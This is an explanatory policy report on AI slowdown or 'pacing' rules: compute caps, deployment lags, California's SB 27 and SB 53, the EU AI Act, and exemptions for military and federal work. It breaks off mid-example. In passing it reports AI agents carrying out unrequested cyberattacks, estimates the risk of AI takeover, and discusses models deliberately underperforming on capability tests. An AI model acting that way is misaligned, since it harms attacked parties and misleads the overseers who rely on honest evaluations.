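# Can regulators enforce an AI slowdown uniformly, and who would be exempt?

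## What an AI slowdown would restrict and what uniform enforcement means

An AI slowdown is a rule or agreement meant to make more capable AI systems arrive later than they otherwise would. It can be a complete halt or something milder, and many supporters of milder measures have called them "pacing" since the summer of 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability appears in a country or in the world. Such a rule would apply first to frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Whether regulators could hold all of them and their foreign rivals to the same limit depends partly on what the rule limits.

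### What goes into a frontier model

Developers need compute, the computing power to train, test and run AI. They measure a training run by its number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the largest runs take more than 10^25. They also need algorithms, which determine how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and skilled staff to invent those algorithms and write the code to test them. AI now does part of this work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now produce most of the code that the big AI companies use, though four years earlier they could hardly write a single coherent line.

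These inputs depend on one another, because progress requires both ideas and the chips to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes both people and AI. Under this formula, halving research compute while holding labour constant reduces progress to 0.5^0.45, or about 73%, of its former rate. In practice, progress would probably fall further, because the AI part of labour also runs on compute.

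Estimates differ on how much AI already contributes to faster AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies, attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, arguing that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, and that this compute accounts for some of the acceleration. The less AI labour contributes, the stronger the case for regulating research compute directly.

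Compute is the easiest input for a regulator to restrict. Chips are physical objects, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* identifies the industry's reliance on large quantities of them, from a very specific supply chain, as a significant source of leverage. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth in compute also halves the growth in AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks AI can complete. The model assumes that AI cannot set off runaway progress through better software alone, and critics contest that assumption.

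A government can hardly ration algorithms, because they are ideas. But it can make companies publish their research, which removes much of the private reward for doing it. It could also limit the number of researchers, an option that Lifland and colleagues list without recommending, or restrict which AI models a company may use for research. According to Larsen and Dean (2026) in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, any such proposal slows AI only if it reduces one of the inputs or makes developers use their inputs less efficiently.

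### The forms a slowdown can take

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project set out four options in rising order of difficulty. The first is a full pause, in which the government would forbid companies to improve frontier models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce this by making companies use all their compute for external inference, which means running finished models for customers. Lifland and colleagues regard a pause as a stopgap until rules exist under which training can resume.

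The proposal's next option sets minimum shares for how a company uses its compute. For example, a company might have to devote 70% to external inference and 25% to "transparent" safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The company would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors would not need to decide whether each experiment really concerns safety, because a company that slipped capabilities work into the safety share would be sharing that work with its competitors. The safety share would start at about 5% and rise once the system worked.

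A compute minimum for safety research does not by itself slow capability progress. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Capabilities are delayed only when the additional safety compute comes from capability research. When it comes from the customers' share, they arrive on the same dates as before. The AI Futures Project's version prevents developers from taking it from customers by also setting a large minimum for them.

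An R&D compute cap pursues the same goal by limiting the share of compute that may go to building more capable AI. Larsen and Dean illustrate it with a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in an "intelligence explosion", a runaway phase of AI-driven AI research. The cap's weak point is the definition of capabilities research. Training runs and experiments on algorithms clearly count, but Larsen and Dean concede that many edge cases remain.

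A deployment lag restricts which models companies can use for AI research, without limiting how much research they do. The August proposal would let companies use a model for this purpose only some months, perhaps nine, after its training finished. Compared with minimum shares, a lag permits faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones, where its supporters think the danger is greatest. The public would also tend to get a model before the developer's own researchers could use it.

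The fourth option caps assessed risk. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a limit, for example 1% a month. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is startling. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, while three companies each running a 1% monthly risk would reach a combined risk of about 40% in seventeen months. Lifland and colleagues arrive at the 1% limit by supposing that a full-speed race carries a 75% risk of AI takeover, and that such regulation could reduce it to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. They consider a risk cap ideal if regulators run it well, but also the option most exposed to bad judgement.

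A compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, is older and blunter than any of these. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. The largest runs already exceed 10^25, so the treaty would forbid new models at the present scale. These thresholds count only training compute. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes an industry shift towards using more compute to run models, and a developer that gains capability this way adds nothing to the count.

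Any of these rules can also be written to take effect only when a set condition is met. IFP, a think tank, proposes an "if-then" version, in which regulators specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and shift resources away from them only once a company crosses the threshold.

### The debate of July to November 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that the signers wanted the option of pacing development later and were not calling for a stop. Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed the letter.

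In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out unrequested cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and others. The plan has three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access; companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits; and democratic governments would then seek terms with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not use "pacing" to mean halting training. White (2026) reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development as safety concerns grow* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the proposal.

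President Trump rejected it within two days. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports his view that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and that only China welcomes the campaign against AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium for a similar reason. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, instead said in MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) that companies frightened by their own models should slow down and stop pretending they needed permission. Congress was divided and inactive, and Garekar thought significant legislation unlikely before a major incident (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

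In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that companies can build it safely. The essay outlines federal legislation that would include a deployment lag of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Meanwhile, Anthropic would observe a 14-day lag as an experiment and delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

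Critics thought the steps were small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a lag of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that a 14-day lag would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic maintained it. Postponing the training run delays automation by two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. These estimates are medians from an uncertain model. Lifland would rather pause AI research immediately, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day lag to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog beside the Grand Canyon.

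Pledges, bills and laws differ in whom they bind. Anthropic's lag is a voluntary pledge that covers only one company, which can end the experiment when it likes. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei credits with advocating embedded evaluators across the industry, is also voluntary. California's SB 27 would impose both an R&D compute cap and a deployment lag, as described in *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), but it is a bill and binds nobody until it passes. California's SB 53 is a law in force, but it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and doesn't limit their speed.

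### Four ways to escape a rule

Enforcement is uniform when every developer that can build the restricted kind of AI faces the same limit and the same penalty for exceeding it. A developer can escape the limit or the penalty in four ways.

According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei's proposed legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a company some distance behind could ignore the restrictions without violating the law.

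It may have permission, through an exemption written into the rule or a waiver that an official grants case by case. During Anthropic's 14 days, for example, a written exemption means staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. Under the transparent-safety proposal, researchers could ask an auditor for a waiver to withhold particular details from publication.

A developer may be exempt in practice if a rule applies to it on paper but nobody enforces the rule. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a company that bribes the government to ignore its use of compute for forbidden work. Concealment can have the same result. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that a developer can get around almost any limit on inputs by using chips that no one effectively monitors.

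A country may also never join a slowdown. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay with an accusation of fearmongering, and White reports that the country has no plans to slow its AI development. An American law would not apply to a Chinese laboratory, however well regulators enforced it at home.

The distinction matters because the remedies are very different. Legislators can change a law's scope or remove a written exemption. Ending a practical exemption requires auditors with access and officials willing to act on what the auditors find. A state outside the agreement has to be persuaded, paid or pressured.

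### Should the rules be equal?

The simplest argument for equal rules is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and talent to those that do not. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown gives developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. Equal rules also leave officials less room for favouritism. Lifland and colleagues point out that a compute limit applies to all frontier companies alike, and that violations are relatively clear-cut. A risk assessment, by contrast, depends on judgement, and a company that suspected bias would struggle to prove it. Concern about favouritism has some basis in recent events. ABC News reports that the Trump administration temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and that the Pentagon tried to label the company a security risk.

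The same rule can affect companies differently. If each company can use at most 15% of its compute for research, one with twice the chips still gets twice the research compute, so the companies keep their ranking. A flat ceiling on training runs instead holds back the leaders while the others catch up.

One argument for unequal rules is that some AI developers pose more danger than others. A start-up far from the frontier adds little risk, and full audits would cost it a great deal. Even among the leading companies, a uniform compute cap doesn't reward a company for adopting a safer but less efficient design. A risk cap would, and Lifland and colleagues consider this one of its main advantages. Amodei would also let rules differ by state. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passage in which Amodei opposes broad preemption, the displacement of state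 law by federal law. Amodei argues that a federal statute should mainly set a minimum standard and that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas.

Unequal terms between countries can serve as an inducement to regulate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a regime in which only states with certified frontier regulation could import advanced chips. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, so the United States, as the leader, might lose little by pacing first. Parrack considers ways the argument could fail, including a collapse of export controls and China pooling its compute while American companies keep theirs separate.

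Lifland and colleagues are more cautious about how long a one-sided slowdown could last. They estimate the American lead at four to eight months, and think China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much Chinese progress relies on American models and methods. On their estimate, a domestic rule can gain about a year of time at most. An international agreement could gain years, potentially decades, but it would need the consent of at least one government that has so far refused to slow down.

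## Which developers a slowdown law would cover

A law to slow AI development needs a test for which companies it covers. American states and the European Union already have such tests in their frontier AI laws, and California's first slowdown bills build on them. The tests usually combine a threshold for training compute with a threshold for money.

### The tests in existing laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 do not limit how fast a company may develop AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the Washington think tank AEI, finds that they centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In September 2026, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026) that the laws' three sponsors were asking leading companies for a separate, independently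 verified agreement to pace development.

California's *SB 53* places its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning counts towards the compute total, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about its models, but it does not need a safety framework.

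A July 2025 amendment introduced the revenue test. In its analysis, the California State Assembly's privacy committee said the test was meant to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups and proposed a threshold of $100 million, which legislators later raised. SB 53 has no separate exemption for universities or for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors, sell nothing and remain outside the group with the heaviest duties.

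New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. It exempted academic research by accredited colleges and universities. To prevent companies from using a university as a front, it also held anyone who acquired full rights to a frontier model responsible as its developer. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also targets large frontier developers.

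The EU's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce that risk. The provider can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users. Open-source developers are exempt from some paperwork, but only if their models carry no systemic risk. The Act excludes military uses and models built solely for scientific research, and it offers small firms simpler ways to comply.

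California may soon adopt the EU's training-compute threshold. AB 1, a bill introduced in December 2026 to strengthen SB 53, would set it at 10^25 floating-point operations, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*.

### SB 27 and the companies it would bind

Unlike the laws above, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is a slowdown measure. California state senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. White (2026), in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that Becker presented the bill with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and said AI development is "just moving too fast".

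The bill would cover each "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Because the test is based on spending, it would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which SB 53's revenue test exempts. Becker said the bill would reach the five laboratories moving fastest, but Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes that the senator did not name them.

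The bill's two pacing rules would begin on 1 April 2027. The first, a cap on R&D compute, would count training, experiments and running AI agents as frontier research. The second, a deployment lag, would bar a company from using a frontier model to automate frontier research, or using the model's output to make material improvements to the company's architectures or training methods, for a set period after the model's weights last changed. During that period, the company could still train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it, or run it for safety and security. The bill leaves the level of the cap and the length of the lag blank, so nobody can yet say how much it would slow developers down.

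From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of progress in other ways, or require that a minimum share of compute go to safety. Focal News describes quarterly reviews of the cap and the lag. A second Focal News article, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), says the office could intervene only after certain findings, such as that progress threatens security or developers' control of their systems. Monthly reports, outside verification and civil fines would back up the rules.

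Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors on it, so they have no reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. Several of the weaknesses they list concern who and what the bill would not cover.

Only research spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts toward the $1 billion test. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on AI research and moves $2.1 billion of it to smaller models. Only $900 million then counts, so the company is exempt from the compute cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies could do this with little disadvantage to themselves.

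Companies that remain covered would also have some freedom in reporting their compute, because the bill measures it in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. A developer with several kinds of chip could make research look like a smaller share of its compute by choosing which chips to run it on and how to count their operations. A company with only one kind would have less room to do this, so the same cap could restrict two competitors unequally. Larsen and Dean instead propose that companies log the hours each chip works and convert them into a common unit, equivalent hours on a standard chip.

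Another bill, SB 11, would go further. Mowshowitz describes it as an outright moratorium. It appears to be state senator Jerry McNerney's bill, which Focal News says would temporarily pause the development of AI that improves itself. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) also describes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Whom such a bill covers depends heavily on how it defines the banned activity. Without a size test, it could reach a start-up or a university group that uses AI agents to design training methods. If it used SB 27's test, it would stop only the largest developers, and the others could continue the same research.

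### Why a fixed compute line loses its grip

A compute threshold set in a statute stays fixed while researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, almost a threefold fall per year.

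If the compute needed for a given capability falls exactly threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^25 / 3^t after t years, or about 3.3×10^24 in one year and 1.1×10^24 in two. A developer who stays just below 10^25 FLOP could therefore, in two years, build a model as capable as one that takes 9×10^25 today. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^25 would exempt stronger models each year.

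At this rate, the requirement falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. Lowering California's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset about two years of progress, after which the new threshold would be as outdated as the old one was when it was replaced. The calculation leaves out gains from using more compute to run a finished model.

The problem is more serious for SB 27 than for a transparency law, because the 10^25 threshold determines which models fall under the lag. A covered company could immediately use a new model for research if it had trained the model with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think such a model could probably already beat the older, larger models that a lag of several months would permit, in which case the lag would do little.

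Whether Lifland and colleagues are right depends on the rate of progress. If efficiency triples each year, it improves by a factor of 3^0.75, or about 2.3, during a nine-month lag. A new model just below the 10^25 FLOP line would then match a nine-month-old model trained with 2.3×10^25 FLOP. To match one trained with 10^26, a company would need a tenfold gain in nine months, far above the historical trend. Their concern therefore assumes either much faster progress or fairly small older models. Faster progress is plausible now that AI does part of the research. Companies can also save compute through distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one.

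The same arithmetic limits what legislators could gain from a longer lag. At the historical rate, efficiency would improve ninefold over two years, so a new small model would compete with a much larger old one.

### Closing the gaps

Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below 10^25. Small companies would lose little protection, since the $1 billion spending test would still exempt them. However, researchers at the covered companies would have to wait to use even a modest new coding assistant.

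A lag based on capability would avoid this. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo describe a version in which a company may use a model for research only if it is no more capable than the models the company had trained some months earlier. The company could use a weak new model immediately but would have to wait to use a stronger one, even if training it took little compute. Capability is difficult to measure, however. Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that regulators could use a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many benchmarks, and add private tests that companies cannot prepare for. Companies might still make their models underperform on purpose, but Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this, for instance by training the model further on research tasks and seeing whether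 hidden ability appears.

Legislators could instead keep the compute threshold and let officials change it. The California State Assembly considered this for SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Under the proposed amendments, a new state body could have updated the definition of a covered model starting in 2027. The EU's AI Act gives a similar power to the European Commission. Under the more cautious SB 53, a state department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature has to enact them. An agency can react faster than a legislature, but it can also come under pressure to set the threshold where it suits a particular company.

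None of these changes would deal with research done by others. Under SB 27, a covered developer could sell access to a new model on the day it finished training. A start-up could immediately use the model to search for better algorithms without adding to the developer's capped compute. Lifland and colleagues worry mainly that the developer would then obtain the results. It might buy the start-up, license its methods or hire its staff.

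The August proposal would partly remedy this by having developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. Larsen and Dean, who rank outside compute among the evasions that worry them most, want companies to state in their compute disclosures that they are not relying on it. Executives would then have to make a false statement to hide such an arrangement, and they could be liable for it if the disclosure had legal force.

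A stricter remedy is a lag that elifland and romeo call "uniform", which applies to outside customers as well as the developer's own staff. It would prevent start-ups from using the newest models early. But it would also delay everyone else's access, and the public would no longer get to know a model before the developer's researchers could use it. Even a uniform lag would not stop useful ideas from spreading through published papers and job changes.

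### Do thresholds favour the largest companies?

According to Mowshowitz, the meaningful restrictions in AB 1 and SB 27 apply only to frontier laboratories, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage to developers they don't cover. He is replying to critics of AI regulation, who often argue that large companies welcome it because it burdens their smaller rivals. That argument has some force where every company must pay for the same paperwork, since a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small budget.

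An invented example shows a case where the reply holds. If SB 27's cap were 15%, the level Larsen and Dean use for illustration, and staff pay were ignored, a leading company that spent $20 billion a year on compute, 64% of it on research, would have to cut its research compute from $12.8 billion to $3 billion. A challenger with $1.2 billion of compute could keep spending $900 million on research, because its research spending would be below the $1 billion test. The leader's advantage in research compute would shrink from about 14 to 1 to a little over 3 to 1, so the law would not favor the leader.

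The challenger would have trouble growing, however. If it raised its research spending to $1.1 billion and its total compute to $1.4 billion, it would become a covered developer and could use only 15% of the total, or $210 million, for research. To spend $1.1 billion on research again, it would need more than $7 billion of total compute, with customers or safety projects to use the other 85%. A young laboratory that spends nearly everything on research lacks the customers an established company already has, so it would do better to stop just below the threshold.

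The rule would help small rivals catch up part of the way and then discourage them from going further. Legislators could reduce this disincentive by letting every company spend $1 billion on research or the amount the percentage allows, whichever is greater. The leading companies would face the same limit as before, but a growing challenger would no longer lose most of its research budget when it crossed the threshold. However, more companies would then do frontier research at substantial scale, which would weaken the slowdown.

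The political support for the bills is also more complicated than large companies protecting themselves. Mowshowitz lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcome the bills, although one OpenAI employee has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its compute caps. These employees are expressing personal views, and their employers may disagree.

### Sparing what already exists

Legislators often make a new rule easier to accept by exempting whatever people have already built, a practice known as grandfathering. The US Clean Air Act of 1970, for example, imposed federal emission standards on new power plants and on old ones that their owners substantially modified. Unmodified old plants faced only state rules, which were generally weaker. Many lawmakers expected these plants to close within a few decades anyway.

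The exemption gave owners a reason to keep old coal plants open. A new plant needed expensive pollution controls and an old one did not, so it often paid to repair the old plant instead of replacing it. Congress tightened the rules for modified plants in 1977, but routine maintenance remained exempt, and utilities and regulators disagreed for decades about how much rebuilding counted as routine. In 1999 the federal government sued several utilities, alleging that they had made major modifications without the required permits. Revesz and Lienke (2016), in *Struggling for Air*, regard the exemption for existing plants as the law's central mistake. Congress partly corrected it in 1990 with a cap on sulphur dioxide emissions that covered old plants too.

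AI models become outdated much faster than power plants. A developer gains little from the permanent right to run a model that competitors will soon surpass, so an exemption for finished models would do less harm than the one for coal plants did. The greater danger is that if a law exempted every model that existed before a certain date, companies would hurry to finish models by that date and then keep improving them through further training.

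SB 27 largely avoids this problem. Its waiting period starts at the last change to a model's weights, so any further training restarts it. Its compute cap applies to a company's whole research programme, regardless of when a particular model first appeared.

The EU's AI Act temporarily exempts existing general-purpose models. Providers of new models had to comply from 2 August 2025, but under Article 111, providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The end date prevents the permanent advantage that old American power plants had. Still, two years can cover most of a frontier model's commercial life, and some models will leave the market before the rules apply to them. A grace period this long would also outlast a slowdown meant to gain about a year.

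### Developers beyond a law's reach

California has unusual leverage because so many of the leading companies have their headquarters there. A company could move its offices or research to another state, and much of the industry's computing already takes place in data centres in other states, such as Texas. Whether moving would free a company from SB 27 depends on its remaining connections to California. The legislature would still have some power over a company that left the state but kept selling to Californians.

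The Supreme Court has allowed states to use this kind of hold. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs affected. But that law concerned a product sold in California, while SB 27 would restrict research inside a company, which might produce a model the company never sells. A company that had moved its research out of California could argue that the state was regulating conduct elsewhere, and courts might treat its case differently.

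The EU faces a similar difficulty. Its AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based, so the Commission has considerable influence over products. It has much less influence over the research that comes before a product, because the Act largely exempts that research, and this is what a slowdown would most need to restrict.

A developer in China that did business in California could formally meet SB 27's spending and compute tests. The state would have no practical way to inspect its data centres, however, and could at most act against its California business. SB 27 could slow Chinese developers indirectly, because they draw on American models and methods, but it cannot hold them to the same limit.

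Other governments may copy what California does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on SB 53's first year, argues that the state's choices in carrying out the law matter for AI governance across the United States and abroad. But Congress could prevent California from making these choices.

In July 2025 the Senate failed to add a five-year ban on state AI rules to a large tax and spending bill. McNerney, who has since proposed the pause on self-improving AI, warned at the time that the ban "could come back in different forms", as Wu (2025) reports in *Craft Congress-Proof AI Law, State Senator Says*. One such form is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that nobody has formally introduced. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would create a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, preempt state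 and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It also notes that the draft could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development. A cap on research compute would be an obvious candidate for such a conflict.

Preemption would end the differences between states and remove any reason to relocate within the country. It would slow developers only if Congress included its own limits in the federal framework. Because the draft's preemption would last three years, states could not regulate model development again until 2030 if Congress passed it in 2027. Lifland and colleagues' median forecasts for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers all fall in 2027, so on their timeline preemption would block state limits during the years when a slowdown would be most useful.

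## Exemptions for armed forces, intelligence agencies and other government bodies

A slowdown law could cover every frontier developer and still exempt their work for defence ministries and intelligence agencies. European and American AI rules already exclude much of this work. An exemption can depend on which body uses the AI, what the work is for, or which model or system is involved, and that choice determines how much frontier research could fall outside the limit.

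### What the European texts exclude

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes any AI system supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity supplies or uses it. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, a private contractor that runs a targeting system for an army is exempt, but the same system falls under the Act if the army lends it to the police for use against ordinary crime.

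Recital 24, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the European Union's AI Act, gives two reasons for the military and national security exemptions. The EU treaties reserve national security to the member states, and public international law already governs military conduct. Under the recital, the provider of a system with both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, but the armed forces can use the system without following the Act's rules for users.

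The clause is less clear about frontier models. It mentions only "AI systems", whereas the Act's exclusion for scientific research also mentions models. A lawyer could argue that a general-purpose model trained solely for a ministry still falls under the Act's rules for such models. The ministry would answer that the member states' reserved powers exempt the model anyway.

Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the exclusion contradicts earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which distinguish between what a state does itself and what it makes companies do. In *Privacy International* (2020), the court held that EU privacy rules applied when British security agencies required telecoms companies to hand over customers' data. A future ruling could narrow the AI Act's exclusion in the same way. Vogiatzoglou also points out that national security is hard to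 separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing, so an agency that does both has some freedom to choose how to classify its work.

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3.2, states need not apply it to activities "related to" the protection of their national security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption because it covers every type of entity. It is also wider than the EU's exemption, which requires a system to serve such purposes exclusively. Work on a system used by both intelligence agencies and consumers can be "related to" national security without meeting the EU's test.

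Security work exempt from the convention must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions, according to the European Commission's (2025) summary. National defence falls outside the convention entirely, so this condition does not apply to it. The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. It would therefore restrict little frontier research even without the security exemption.

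### National security systems in US federal rules

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget instructed federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and keep people in charge of it. The instructions do not apply to AI within national security systems. Federal law defines these as information systems that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence, military command, weapons or some codemaking and codebreaking, or that are critical to a military or intelligence mission. Systems for classified information also qualify. Routine office software, such as payroll, does not qualify even when the Pentagon uses it.

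This exclusion depends on the system's function, regardless of whether soldiers or contractors operate it. President Biden issued separate rules for national security systems in October 2024. They forbade a few uses, such as removing human control over a decision to launch nuclear weapons. Because these are presidential rules for the executive branch, a later president can change them.

None of these federal rules restricts how companies train models. Congress might still borrow the definition of a national security system for a slowdown law, since agencies and contractors already know it. The definition would fit poorly because a general-purpose model has no settled function during training, so a company could describe almost any new model as critical to some future military mission.

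### Why a state cannot bind the Pentagon

California can set rules for its own agencies, but it has very little power over federal ones. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court has held that states may not tax or regulate the federal government's operations without the consent of Congress, a doctrine known as intergovernmental immunity. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Court ruled that Maryland could not punish a Post Office driver for lacking a state driving licence. By the same reasoning, California could not make the Pentagon or the National Security Agency comply with a compute cap, even in a federal data centre in California.

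Congress can allow states to regulate federal facilities. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that Kentucky could not demand air-pollution permits from federal facilities. Congress amended the Clean Air Act the following year to let states do so. The president can still exempt a federal source of pollution for up to a year at a time if the "paramount interest of the United States" requires it.

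A private company with a federal contract has much less protection. A state may regulate it unless the rule discriminates against the federal government or its contractors, or conflicts with federal law. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Court let a state impose reporting and labelling rules on companies that shipped liquor to military bases. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), it struck down a compensation law that singled out federal contract workers at a nuclear site. SB 27, California's slowdown bill, would probably pass the discrimination test because it would apply to every company above its spending and compute thresholds.

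*GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022) is a greater obstacle. The federal appeals court for the western states found that California probably could not apply its ban on private prisons to immigration detention centres, because the state would then control how a federal agency did its job. A company could make a similar argument if the Pentagon ordered a new frontier model and SB 27's cap prevented the company from training it. The argument would be weaker if the company had room under the cap but chose to use it for commercial research. The president could strengthen the company's position by using the Defense Production Act to require it to put the Pentagon's order ahead of others, because a state rule that made the order impossible to fill would then conflict with a federal statute.

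Secrecy would also complicate public reporting. Lifland and colleagues describe how SB 27 would require companies to publish "frontier visibility reports" on their models' capabilities and how they divide their compute. A company cannot lawfully disclose a classified project to the public or to state officials who lack clearance, so it would have to omit the project or hide it inside a larger total.

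California's transparency law, SB 53, does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The same clause in SB 27 would matter far more, because it would remove part of the slowdown's limit rather than a reporting requirement. The agency and the developer would also write the terms that create the conflict.

As Lifland and colleagues describe it, SB 27 does not distinguish between customers. A defence ministry could buy access to a new model during the lag, and the compute used to serve the model would not count towards the cap. American forces would therefore keep immediate access to every new model, but they would lose some of the research that leads to the next one.

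The preemption clause in the Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft, would leave little state law to apply to a military contractor, which would make the problem of state power less pressing. Congress would then have to decide whether its own framework covers the Pentagon. Courts presume that the word "person" in a federal statute does not include the government, so a law that regulated any "person" who trains a frontier model would probably not cover federal agencies unless Congress named them.

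### One model, two customers

The effect of an exemption depends heavily on how it is drafted. Suppose a company has one million AI chips and may use 15% of them, or 150,000, for capabilities research. It trains one general-purpose model, sells it to the public and licenses it to a defence ministry. The ministry also pays the company to use 200,000 of those chips for research on making the model better at planning and writing software.

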